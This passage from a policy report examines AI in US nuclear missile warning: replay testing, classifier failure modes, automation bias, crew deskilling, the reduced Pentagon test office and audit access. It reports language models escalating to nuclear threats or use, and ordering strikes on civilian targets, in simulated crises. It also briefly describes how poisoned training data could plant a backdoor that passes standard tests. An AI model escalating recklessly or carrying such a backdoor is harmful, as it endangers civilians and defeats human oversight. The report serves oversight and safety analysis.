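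Misses are also harder to notice than false alarms. Crews can investigate a false alarm and soon learn that no missile arrived, but they learn of a missed launch only from another source, such as a radar or a government's announcement of a space launch, because the system produces no alert. For software further along the chain that judges whether North America is under attack, there are no real attacks to test it on.

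### What replay adds

Replaying old data can make up for much of the testing time lost after an update. If the Space Force has kept the data its infrared satellites have collected since 2011, engineers could run 15 years of it through a new model in far less time. A run with no false alarms would lower the limit from 12 false alarms a year to one in five years. Engineers could also keep a library of every known launch and reject any version that misses a launch its predecessor detected.

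These figures hold only if the engineers did not train the model on the recordings they use to test it. The engineers can also spoil a test by adjusting the model after each failure and replaying the same data until it passes, because the final result then mostly shows that they fitted the model to the test. An independent office could prevent this by keeping some recordings from the supplier. It would also need to check what the archive contains. If the old software stored only the detections it classified as important, a replay could not show whether the new model would catch faint launches that the old software discarded.

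Recordings of past launches cannot cover a missile that has never been launched. A new engine might burn for less time or produce a dimmer plume. A rival planning a surprise attack also has good reason not to practise its deception in view of American satellites, so recordings of Russian and Chinese launches contain what those governments were willing to let others observe. Testers have to simulate the missing cases using intelligence estimates that could be wrong.

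No archive covers 300 years either, so confidence in very low rates has to come partly from the system's design. Suppose two alarms each go off falsely no more than once in five years, and a warning counts as confirmed only if both sound within ten minutes of each other. If their errors had unrelated causes, they would coincide less than once in 600,000 years. In practice, shared causes would produce almost all the coincidences, so they would happen more often than that.

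### How learned models fail

A learned model is most reliable on inputs like those in its training data, but it may still return a confident answer for an input that is quite different. Suppose a simple classifier uses only the brightness of a detection, *b*, and calculates the chance that the detection is a missile as 1/(1 + e^(5−*b*)). In training, brightness ranged from 2 to 8, and bright detections were usually missiles. A detection at 8 scores 0.95.

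Suppose an exceptionally intense fire produces a brightness of 20. The classifier was trained on nothing like it, but gives it a score above 0.9999, higher than for any missile in the training data. A new missile with a dim plume, at a brightness of 1, scores only 0.02, so the classifier puts the probability that this real launch is harmless at 98 percent. Both scores follow correctly from the formula, and neither indicates that the input was unlike the training data.

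Real classifiers use more features and more complicated formulas, but they can fail in the same way. Engineers can add a separate check that flags inputs outside the range of the training data. This check would catch both examples, but it might miss an event whose features are each normal but occur in a new combination. The Federation warns in its memo that language models can also generate false statements presented as fact, and that people may trust them too much because they read well.

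An attacker who could alter the training examples or their labels might also cause a model to behave normally except under conditions the attacker chose. Standard tests would probably not include those conditions, so the model would pass. The Federation of American Scientists adds that tampered code could have a similar effect, and that the tampering could go unnoticed because large models are opaque. Removing such a model might not solve the problem, because any replacement trained on the same data could have the same flaw. An authority would need to know which data each model was trained on, including the models in its fallback system.

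It is also hard to trace why a learned model gave a particular answer, because its knowledge is stored as a vast set of numbers instead of readable rules. Lin writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that such a model works by statistical association, so it may show which features were associated with an answer but cannot by itself show the cause.

Engineers can still experiment, for example by changing one feature at a time and observing how the score moves. If a false alarm disappears when they lower the altitude, altitude probably mattered, but they still don't know which other tracks would cause the same error. When a faulty chip causes a false alarm, technicians can replace it and test the new one. Engineers may retrain a learned model after a false alarm and find that it now scores the same track correctly, but they have little proof that they have fixed anything else.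 The retrained model also has no record yet of operating without false alarms.

### Language models in imaginary crises

Testers cannot replay launches to evaluate the summaries and suggested options that language models might supply, and they often have no correct answer to compare them with. Researchers have instead given models imaginary crises and recorded what the models chose.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reviews the earlier studies. In one 2024 study, most models escalated games between invented countries, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern. In another that year, models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models tested are now obsolete, and the studies' main contribution was to help researchers decide what to measure.

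The benchmark itself, released in August 2026, is much larger. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The team turned these into 9,514 prompts by placing different countries in the decision-maker's role and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight American and Chinese models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, answered each prompt five times, for a total of about 380,000 responses.

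In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using either conventional or nuclear force. The share of answers that chose a nuclear option ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Claude never recommended nuclear use, and each of the other models did so in less than 2 percent of its answers.

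For someone deciding whether to allow a briefing tool, the inconsistency may be more worrying. A model's five answers all agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. On 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Some of this variation comes from the test, which shuffled the order of the options and used a setting that allows randomness in the output. A supplier could choose a steadier setting, but consistent answers can still be bad. Gemini was the most consistent model and gave the same answer all five times on 72 percent of escalation prompts, but it also recommended both nuclear use and no escalation more often than any other model.

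Models also chose a nuclear option more often when advising North Korea (31 percent of answers) than when advising the United States (10 percent). Jensen and colleagues do not call this a bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines. They also acknowledge that a single multiple-choice question in English is far from how anyone would use such a tool. The study has no human comparison, so it is unknown how often experts would contradict themselves if asked the same question five times.

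Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested models in long games instead of single questions. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's move, then declared an intention and chose an action that did not have to match it. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

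In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which have a limited purpose on the battlefield. No model chose any of the eight available concessions. All-out nuclear war occurred in three games, but a model deliberately chose it in only one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a less violent move, which became all-out war under a rule that imitates accidents by randomly making some moves more violent.

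Part of the gap between Payne's 95 percent and the benchmark's 2 percent exists because they measure different things. An average game lasted about 16 turns, which gave the two players 32 opportunities to use nuclear weapons. If each opportunity had a 2 percent chance, independently of the others, 48 percent of games would have included nuclear use. The remaining gap probably comes from the design of the game, in which models played leaders with assigned personalities, remembered earlier moves and could win or lose.

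GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne concludes that safety tests must vary the time pressure, which seems right for a tool that would brief a president with minutes to decide. But there were few games, and each deadline was part of a particular story, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time from that of the scenario.

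*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, October 2025) is a benchmark of military decisions about conventional air strikes, so it bears on nuclear warning only indirectly. Drinkall ran 90 simulations with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1, each with a single model controlling six invented countries for 14 turns. LLaMA ordered at least one strike on a purely civilian target in about two-thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in a third and Gemini in a sixth. The average civilian harm per strike on a civilian or dual-use target rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, on a rough scale based on past attacks. A single-question test would not have shown that rise. The models are now old, and Drinkall does not claim that the results predict how versions adapted for the military would behave.

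This evidence has little bearing on a track filter, which only scores tracks. A filter has not learned from books on nuclear strategy and does not choose between threats and concessions. Its mistakes depend on its sensors and training tracks, so recorded launches are the right test for it. An official who wanted to remove FORGE because of Payne's 95 percent would be relying on evidence about a different kind of software. Likewise, a filter's perfect score on recorded launches would not justify letting a language model brief the president. Even among briefing tools, Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each finished system separately, because its instructions, documents and connected tools could change its answers.

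### The Pentagon's smaller test office

Suppliers and programme managers have an interest in a good result, so someone independent should check their tests. The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation does this for major American weapon systems. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over poorly tested weapons, and the office reports to both the defense secretary and Congress.

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing-oversight office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. A defence official told DefenseScoop that it had employed 82 civilians and 12 military personnel. In his memo, Hegseth forecast that the cuts would save $300 million a year. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) reported that former officials thought the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions but might not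 affect safety.

A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told the auditors that they had taken on more programmes, including some outside their expertise. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) also reports that the office lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped, and that it has lost some of its secure workspace. The loss of workspace could matter especially for nuclear warning, where much of the evidence is classified.

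The branch for space and strategic warfare, which seems the most likely to cover missile warning, fell from 14 civilian posts to three in June 2025. It had recovered to nine by January 2026, according to a table in GAO's report. The table's figures for the whole office add up to 89 posts before the cuts, 30 just after them and 45 by January. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives a different starting figure from the same audit, 126 authorised civilian posts.

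The number of programmes the office oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly because some had finished testing, merged or ended. In February 2026 it covered only 15 of roughly 110 efforts in the "middle tier", a faster route for buying and fielding new systems. Staff feared that the military services could use this route to avoid tests the law would otherwise require. However, Military Times notes that the audit did not confirm any case of a fault reaching troops undetected.

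Congress has since required the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its job. The administration nevertheless proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds for 2027, according to Lebanon24's *البنتاغون يحجب تقارير اختبار الأسلحة.. مخاوف من إخفاء العيوب؟*, which relays reporting by the American magazine Responsible Statecraft. Test methods need work as well as staffing. In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations for updating the Pentagon's test policies, such as involving testers earlier and testing repeatedly as a system develops. Both would suit software that changes every few months. The Pentagon fully accepted seven but had carried out none by August 2026, according to a letter from members of Congress published by Senator Warren's office (2026).

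By the end of July 2026, the test office had also taken all its public annual reports off its website. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross demanded an explanation, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). Lebanon24 reports that the Pentagon removed them because adversaries could use AI to combine unclassified details into a map of American weaknesses. That is a real risk, particularly for missile warning, and authorised people can still read the reports on an internal network. But outsiders have lost one of the few official sources where they could have learned that a weapon or warning system had failed its tests.

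## Keeping crews able to work without the AI

Even when a test shows that a component is unsafe, an authority can switch it off only if crews can do its work. This becomes harder the longer the component runs. While it works well, people check its output less, so they take longer to notice when it fails. They also do less of the task themselves and may lose the skill to do it without the component.

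Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead to an error of commission, in which someone acts on wrong output, for example by reporting sun glint as a missile because the software labelled it one. It can also lead to an error of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine gave no alert, for example by missing a real launch that a filter discarded. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject output that is correct.

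Trusting automation too much and trusting it too little have both contributed to deaths in air defence, which is closely related to missile warning. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) traces two accidents in 2003, which killed three people, partly to failures in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification. The established practice had been to default to the automatic settings. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the opposite error on the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgement instead.

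### Experiments on automation bias

Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with a modest amount and 16 percent for those with the most. A little familiarity with AI therefore seems to make people rely on it more than having none.

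These rates measure reliance rather than error, because they include changes from a wrong answer to a right one. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice rounds, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing, so many had good reason to take advice. Those who got every practice round right later changed their answers 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right. This suggests that the two human effects could reinforce each other, since crews who lose skill may also become less willing to overrule the machine.

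Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 of the original participants of similar age and education. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. For only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, the estimates were 8.3 and 18.2 percent after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

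Military training may explain the gap, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers and took the test three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar. The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested. That is sensible if the tests were good, but crews told that a warning component had passed its tests might also trust it in situations the tests did not cover.

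The same paper reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds, which is probably an overestimate. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant. But their totals, 516 rounds for cadets and 1,592 for the public, are close to the 524 and 1,560 we would expect if they had counted every easier round with AI advice. In that case, many of the "rejections" would come from people who already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change.

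In two experiments for *Black Box Warfare* (2026), 2,015 serving Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real AI targeting aid. The abstract, quoted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong aversion to the algorithm, especially when a strike could cause heavy collateral damage. An officer who knows that a false warning could contribute to a nuclear launch might be just as cautious, but that caution would not help if the software failed to show an enemy launch.

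*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed senior American officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer rated their trust in a series of imaginary AI systems whose precision, autonomy, purpose and other features varied at random. Trust averaged 0.70 out of 1 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. Officers also trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes, and more when humans kept some control. These are opinions about systems in an invented war, so they do not show whether the officers would catch an AI system's mistake.

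Trusting a more precise system is reasonable, but it can lead to mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Crews are therefore likely to check a component less if it is good enough to be used in nuclear warning.

Crews may make errors more often than the cadets did. The advice in the experiment was wrong about half the time, whereas a useful component would nearly always be right. Participants also committed to an answer before seeing the advice, but an operator may see the software's label and the track together. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, which are the main danger if a filter hides tracks.

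### Does the skill fade?

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. After that, the AI was on or off depending on the date, so the same 19 doctors kept doing some examinations without it.

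In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the 648 examinations they did without AI. They had almost 28 years' experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The researchers did not assign doctors or periods at random, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, although the fall remained after adjustment for age and sex. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from waiting lists. Busier doctors may find fewer adenomas. Even with the AI on, they found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, below the original rate. The tool may have made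 them less attentive whether or not it was on, or the workload or the patients may have lowered detection in both cases.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) responded to the Polish study in a letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They suggest that when a tool reliably does one part of the job, doctors may shift their attention to other parts. In their view, this is harmful only if institutions fail to preserve the skills needed when the tool is absent or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant only to generate hypotheses. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a later review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

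A Norwegian trial, however, found little sign that doctors lost skill after using AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3 percent of patients before, 26.7 percent during and 27.2 percent after. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with the AI, then fell to 36.3 percent without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, their final rate was about the same as at the start.

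The trial was too small to exclude a modest loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a 24 percent fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12 percent rise. The Polish study's central estimate was a 31 percent fall in the odds of finding an adenoma. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a third, long-term colonoscopy study, is also reassuring.

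Both results could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the AI is gone. That would favour removal in the long run, but a warning centre must work from the first night without AI. The Norwegian averages cover months of examinations, so they could hide a drop in performance in the first few weeks.

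### From hospitals and surveys to warning crews

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticisms of one type of military AI do not always apply to another. Likewise, findings on skill loss in colonoscopy may not apply to missile warning. Doctors and infrared operators both search noisy images for faint signs, sometimes guided by a machine's marks. But doctors find adenomas in about a quarter of patients, whereas operators have never seen a nuclear attack. Researchers do not appear to have published an experiment on skill loss in missile-warning crews, so the size of any loss is unknown.

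Warning crews have some protections that survey participants lack, including training, strict procedures and a colleague who can check their work. How much the colleague helps depends on how independently the two people work. Suppose each of two operators misses a wrong label one time in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it one time in 25. But if they see the same label on the same screen, the second operator might miss it three times in five when the first has missed it. Both would then miss it about one time in eight.

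In the Polish study, the doctors still did 47 percent of their examinations without the AI after they began using it, far more unaided practice than a warning centre is likely to schedule. If the AI caused the fall in detection, practice alone was not enough to prevent it.

### Why a human in the loop is not enough

Operators can judge only what reaches them, so a promise to keep a human in the loop does not solve these problems. If the false-track software hides tracks instead of labelling them, a human could approve or reject every remaining report and still miss a launch among the hidden tracks.

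The next person in the chain may also mistake an operator's approval of the software's label for independent confirmation. A senior officer who receives the operator's report may believe that the software and the operator reached the same conclusion separately, when the operator only repeated the software's.

Crews also have only three minutes to report under Blair's schedule. If it took four minutes to open the unfiltered data, find the track and compare it with other sources, they would have to report before they finished checking. Shanahan expects automation bias to be worst under this kind of time pressure, ambiguity and stress.

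Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes a hopeful version of military AI, in which people hand technical details to the system and spend more time on strategic choices. Without the AI, missile warning crews would have to handle those details themselves. Years of reliable performance can also make crews less likely to doubt the system. Petrov doubted the 1983 alarm partly because his warning system was new, but an officer whose component had worked well for ten years would not have that reason for doubt.

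### Preserving the ability to work by hand

Four measures could help crews keep the skills they need to work without an AI component. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend one of them, regular work or simulation with the AI off. No published trial appears to have tested the other three on missile-warning crews, so the case for them rests mainly on the nature of the work.

| Measure | Main cost | Signs that it has lapsed |
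|---|---|---|
| Regular shifts without the component | Slower work and more staff on those shifts | Commanders cancel them in busy periods; nobody records the results |
| Injected errors | Time to design tests; risk of confusing a test with a real event | Crews catch errors only on announced days; old tests remain after an update |
| Raw data on display | Screen space, data links and upkeep of older software | Nobody notices when the feed fails; new operators cannot read it |
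| Staffing at manual levels | Pay for people who seem unnecessary while the component works | Posts stay vacant; the centre has to borrow staff for drills |

Raw data help most if operators see them before the software's answer. Operators could record their own judgement of a track and only then reveal the label, as participants did in the aircraft experiments. This would use part of the three minutes, so a centre might require it only for a sample of routine tracks, but it would have to keep the unfiltered feed running for all of them.

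On shifts when the crew works without the software, it could still run out of their sight while a supervisor at another desk checked its output for launches the crew missed. The centre would then keep most of the software's protection and could measure the crew's performance separately. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend auditing performance with and without AI as two indicators, because a combined figure can hide a decline. Suppose the software misses 2 percent of launches and the crew misses 5 percent, independently. Then 0.1 percent of launches will be missed by both. If the crew's miss rate rises to 15 percent, the combined miss rate rises only to 0.3 percent, and the crew's decline may go unnoticed until someone switches the software off.

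Deliberately adding wrong labels gives crews practice at catching errors in software that is rarely wrong. At the 6,500 events a month that Sodders reported, an eight-hour shift would handle about 72. If the software mislabelled one event in 1,000, a crew would encounter a wrong label about once in 14 shifts. Trainers could add one to every shift, but they would have to keep it out of the live reporting system, because the training tape caused a false attack warning in November 1979. Crews might also start to assume that any surprising event was a test. A separate training console would reduce both risks, though crews would then know they were training.

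A few tests cannot show whether skill has declined. In a month with 20 injected launches, a crew that normally misses 5 percent has about a 1 in 13 chance of missing three or more. A crew that has declined to missing 15 percent still has a 40 percent chance of missing no more than two. Over 100 tests, the first crew would miss five on average and the second 15, a difference that is much easier to detect. Even good scores would leave some doubt. Shanahan considers exercises crucial but thinks they cannot reproduce how the whole nuclear command system would behave in a crisis.

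Staffing is probably the most expensive measure and the most tempting to cut. Suppose each event takes ten minutes to check, an operator can spend half of every shift on this work, and it takes five people to keep one position filled around the clock. Without the filter, checking 6,500 events a month takes about 1,080 hours, which requires three positions, or 15 people. If the filter hides 80 percent of events, one position, or five people, is enough. Keeping enough staff to work without the filter therefore means paying ten people whom the software seems to have replaced.

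If the centre let those ten people go and later had to switch off the filter, the remaining position would have 1,080 hours of work a month and only 730 hours to do it in. Even if its operators never paused, they would leave about a third of the events unchecked. Some Pentagon staff returned to spreadsheets after the 2026 removal of Claude, but the centre would need trained people as well as its old tools. Until it could borrow or train them, its commander would have to choose between using an unsafe filter and leaving many events unchecked.

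## Auditing a system whose details are secret

A commander can decide whether to switch off an unsafe filter only if someone has found that it is unsafe. Tests may miss the problem, partly because the model, the data and the crews' habits can change after a component enters service. In an audit, someone independent compares what the component does in service, and how people use it, with what the authority approved. In nuclear warning, the auditor needs records that very few people are allowed to read.

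### What an auditor needs

| Item | What it would show | What can block access |
|---|---|---|
| List of uses | Where the component's output goes | Compartments; users who never declared their connection |
| Training and test data | What the model learned from, and whether the tests reused it | Classified sensor recordings; data the supplier owns |
| Exact model version | Whether the model in service is the one testers approved | Supplier updates that the contract does not require anyone to report |
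| Change history | Who approved each change and what they retested | Development records that belong to the supplier |
| Operating logs | What the component received and produced when it made an error | Classification; software that discards what it rejects |
| Records of overrides | When crews rejected the component's answer, and who was right | Crews who did not write down their reasons |
| Right to run tests | Behaviour on cases the supplier did not choose | Licence terms; lack of a secure place to test |

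A missing item can make another much less useful. Suppose a classifier labels a sun glint as a missile in March, and the supplier replaces the model in April. An auditor who in June has the March log but not the March model can confirm the error, but cannot run the old model to test which other tracks would have caused the same error.

Records of overrides are also easy to misread. If crews rejected 60 of the software's labels in its first month but only ten a month by a year later, the software may have improved or the crews may have stopped checking the labels. To tell which, the auditor would have to find out what each track really was.

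Some of this record-keeping already exists. According to Hayes, SI 534-16, the 2011 instruction on missile warning, defines four kinds of reporting error in theatre warning: a false report, a missed event, one missile reported twice, and a missile reported as the wrong type. Crews had to explain known misidentifications of missile type in a daily report, and immediately report any change in a unit's capability that would last more than two minutes. An auditor could judge a learned component by the same four categories, but would also need to know which model version produced each error.

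Supplier ownership could become less of an obstacle. According to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026), both chambers' drafts of the fiscal year 2027 defence act would make "government purpose rights" the default in contracts. These rights generally let the government use a company's technical data for its own purposes and share them with other contractors. But the Senate's version is narrower and does not specify how the rights would apply to subcontractors and commercial suppliers, which may have built the model.

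### Who can look inside

The programme office that buys a component normally has the best access, because it manages the contract and can demand records as a condition of payment. But it also has a strong interest in delivering on time, and it may know less about the component than its access suggests. GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026) examined the Space Development Agency, which is buying at least 300 to 500 small satellites to detect and track missiles. The agency told the auditors that it relied on informal assessments by its contractors to judge whether the technology was ready.

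Nuclear safety certification is stricter, but its main purpose is to prevent nuclear weapons from exploding by accident or being armed or launched without authority. A classifier at a satellite ground station does none of these things, so it probably falls outside this review. In a separate check in 2011, an office within Strategic Command certified the infrared satellites' data for both theatre and strategic warning. That office could presumably have refused a bad data source, but it belonged to a command that relied on the data. Certifying a data source would also provide little assurance about a model that changes every few months.

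The Pentagon's operational test office has a legal right to any department records it considers necessary, but it reviews only the programmes on its oversight list and now has about half its former staff. The Pentagon's inspector general can audit almost anything in the department and can subpoena documents from contractors. However, the defense secretary may stop an audit that would require access to sensitive operational plans, intelligence, or other information whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. Nuclear warning could easily fall into one of these categories. The secretary must explain to Congress any decision to stop an audit.

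GAO works for Congress, so it is more independent. It can sue an agency that withholds records, although the law exempts some intelligence records and lets the president or the budget director withhold certain others. It audited NORAD's warning computers in 1981 after they produced false alarms. But GAO can only recommend changes, and it usually needs a request from Congress to begin an audit.

Congressional committees can hold closed hearings, issue subpoenas and refuse to fund a component until they get an answer. But few of their staff have both the clearances and the technical knowledge to question a supplier about training data. For the most sensitive programmes, the defence secretary can restrict briefings to the senior member of each party on each defence committee. Committees also lose experience at elections. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the House subcommittee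 on strategic forces will have new leaders from both parties in January 2027.

Congress requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of waiving Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, according to AGORA, a database of AI legislation. The notice must describe the system, the reason for the waiver and its expected duration, and may include a classified annex. A missile-warning classifier is not a weapon, so the Pentagon could install one without a waiver, and the committees would receive no notice.

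### What a public audit can reach

GAO's work on the new satellites shows how much an auditor can publish about missile warning. Its staff visited a ground operations centre, a government data-processing facility and seven contractor sites, and interviewed officials from Northern Command, Space Command and Strategic Command. The report names the companies, gives the number of satellites in each batch, and explains how data would travel from orbit to military leaders.

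GAO also found the agency's claims about the maturity of its tracking satellites inaccurate. The Pentagon rates new technology from 1, a basic principle, to 9, a system proven in real operations. The agency had claimed that the satellites in its next two batches had reached levels 6 and 7 before work on them began, but none of the companies GAO checked had finished demonstrating such a satellite in low orbit. One contractor had rated its flight software at only level 4 when the programme started.

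The agency had missed such problems partly because it rated each satellite as a single technology. The same practice could hide an immature AI model. An agency may rate a whole ground system as ready because its antennas and displays are well tested, even though its classifier has barely been tested. An auditor would need a separate rating for the classifier.

Operating logs kept on the ground may also be incomplete. GAO says each satellite will process its infrared images on board, pick out possible missiles and convert them into tracks, which it sends to the ground. If it sends nothing else, an auditor can examine the tracks but not the detections the satellite rejected, and a missed missile would not appear in the log. The agency says it has sent raw data down in a demonstration, so operators could perhaps collect regular samples for auditors.

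GAO set out to examine the agency's plans, risks, requirements, schedule and costs, but not how often the software would miss a launch. Congress could ask GAO to investigate that, but much of the answer would probably have to stay classified. The audit took 27 months, longer than the two years between the agency's contracts for new batches. GAO did not obtain the newest satellite contracts, announced the month before it published its report. If an audit of FORGE had started in October 2025 and taken as long, all four of SciTec's promised deliveries would have been due before the report came out.

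Poor communication was a barrier as well as secrecy. The military commands that will use the satellites told GAO they did not know enough about how the agency set requirements or when it would deliver some capabilities. Officials at those commands also said nobody had asked for their views on the missile-tracking demonstrations. These officials already have clearance for missile-warning information, so better communication might help them more than wider access to secrets.

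### How late outsiders see the procedures

SI 534-16 is dated 26 September 2011. The government released it on 5 November 2018, after the Nautilus Institute, a research organisation, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act. Hayes, the institute's director, published his analysis on 15 July 2026. Outsiders therefore waited seven years for the text and almost 15 for a detailed public explanation, and newer orders may have replaced it by then.

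The government was responsible for at most the first seven years. The rest of the delay shows that releasing a document may achieve little if few people have the time, money and knowledge to interpret it. Redactions also limit what an outsider can learn. For example, the released text mentions ten measures of how well theatre warning performs but omits them.

A seven-year delay is especially damaging when software changes often. If FORGE received a new model every six months, outsiders who obtained its procedures after seven years would be reading about a model 14 versions out of date.

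Officials can also keep unclassified documents from the public. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing military targets, adding a chapter that envisages AI starting actions while humans monitor it. The document is unclassified, but the public can read only the 2018 version, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The public learned of the change because Bloomberg's reporters had seen the new text.

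### What became of the 2024 rules

In October 2024 President Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI, NSM-25. Its accompanying risk management framework prohibited agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop from actions critical to informing or carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. It also required agencies to list their "high-impact" uses of AI every year. That list could have given a cleared auditor a starting point, though agencies may not have counted every warning classifier as high-impact.

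Both documents outlasted the change of president. In December 2025, WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) noted that nobody had rescinded the framework. President Trump did so on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaces NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The administration argued that NSM-25 had slowed the adoption of AI and left the military dependent on single suppliers.

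The new memorandum gave officials 90 days, until 3 September, to issue a policy on AI in national security systems, including reporting requirements. It set the same deadline for a classified annex and an update to Directive 3000.09, but no updated directive appears to have been published. Officials also had until early October to send the White House standard methods for testing national security AI. The memorandum does not mention an inventory, but the new policy could restore what auditors lost if it requires each agency to list its AI uses.

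The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system the military depends on "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". This could help auditors considerably, because an agency that enforced it would have to record what the supplier changed and who approved it. But the memorandum does not define "materially", so a supplier might not report a small retraining.

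The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, criticises the memorandum for giving agencies little detail on how to protect rights. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, instead sees it as part of a more cautious turn by an administration that had previously placed relatively few limits on AI companies. For nuclear warning, much depends on the policy and the annex, and outsiders will not be able to read the annex.

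Public inventories of federal AI uses will not include AI in NC3. Federal rules require most civilian agencies to publish such an inventory each year, but the rules do not cover national security systems, which by law include systems used for the command and control of military forces.

### Is there any guidance for AI in NC3?

In September 2025 Jon Wolfsthal, then director of global risk at the Federation of American Scientists, told Politico that "as far as we can tell" the Pentagon had no standing guidance on adding AI to nuclear command and control (Hirsh 2025, *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*). He added that Directive 3000.09 did not yet apply specifically to nuclear weapons. Two months earlier, the Federation had stated more broadly that no government guidance existed "to manage or constrain" future AI in nuclear command, control and communications.

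The broader statement went too far because two policies constrained the use of AI. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review contained the human-in-the-loop rule, and the 2024 framework, still in force at the time, repeated it as a prohibition. Wolfsthal's version is easier to defend because those rules did not specify how an official should decide whether a particular classifier was good enough for early warning. His "as far as we can tell" also matters because the Pentagon may have classified guidance.

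Nothing published since Wolfsthal spoke appears to set standards specifically for AI in nuclear early warning. The 2026 defence act orders a framework for assessing AI models across the Pentagon by June 2027. WilmerHale reports that the framework must cover performance, testing, security and ethics, but need not list prohibited or high-risk uses, as the 2024 framework did.

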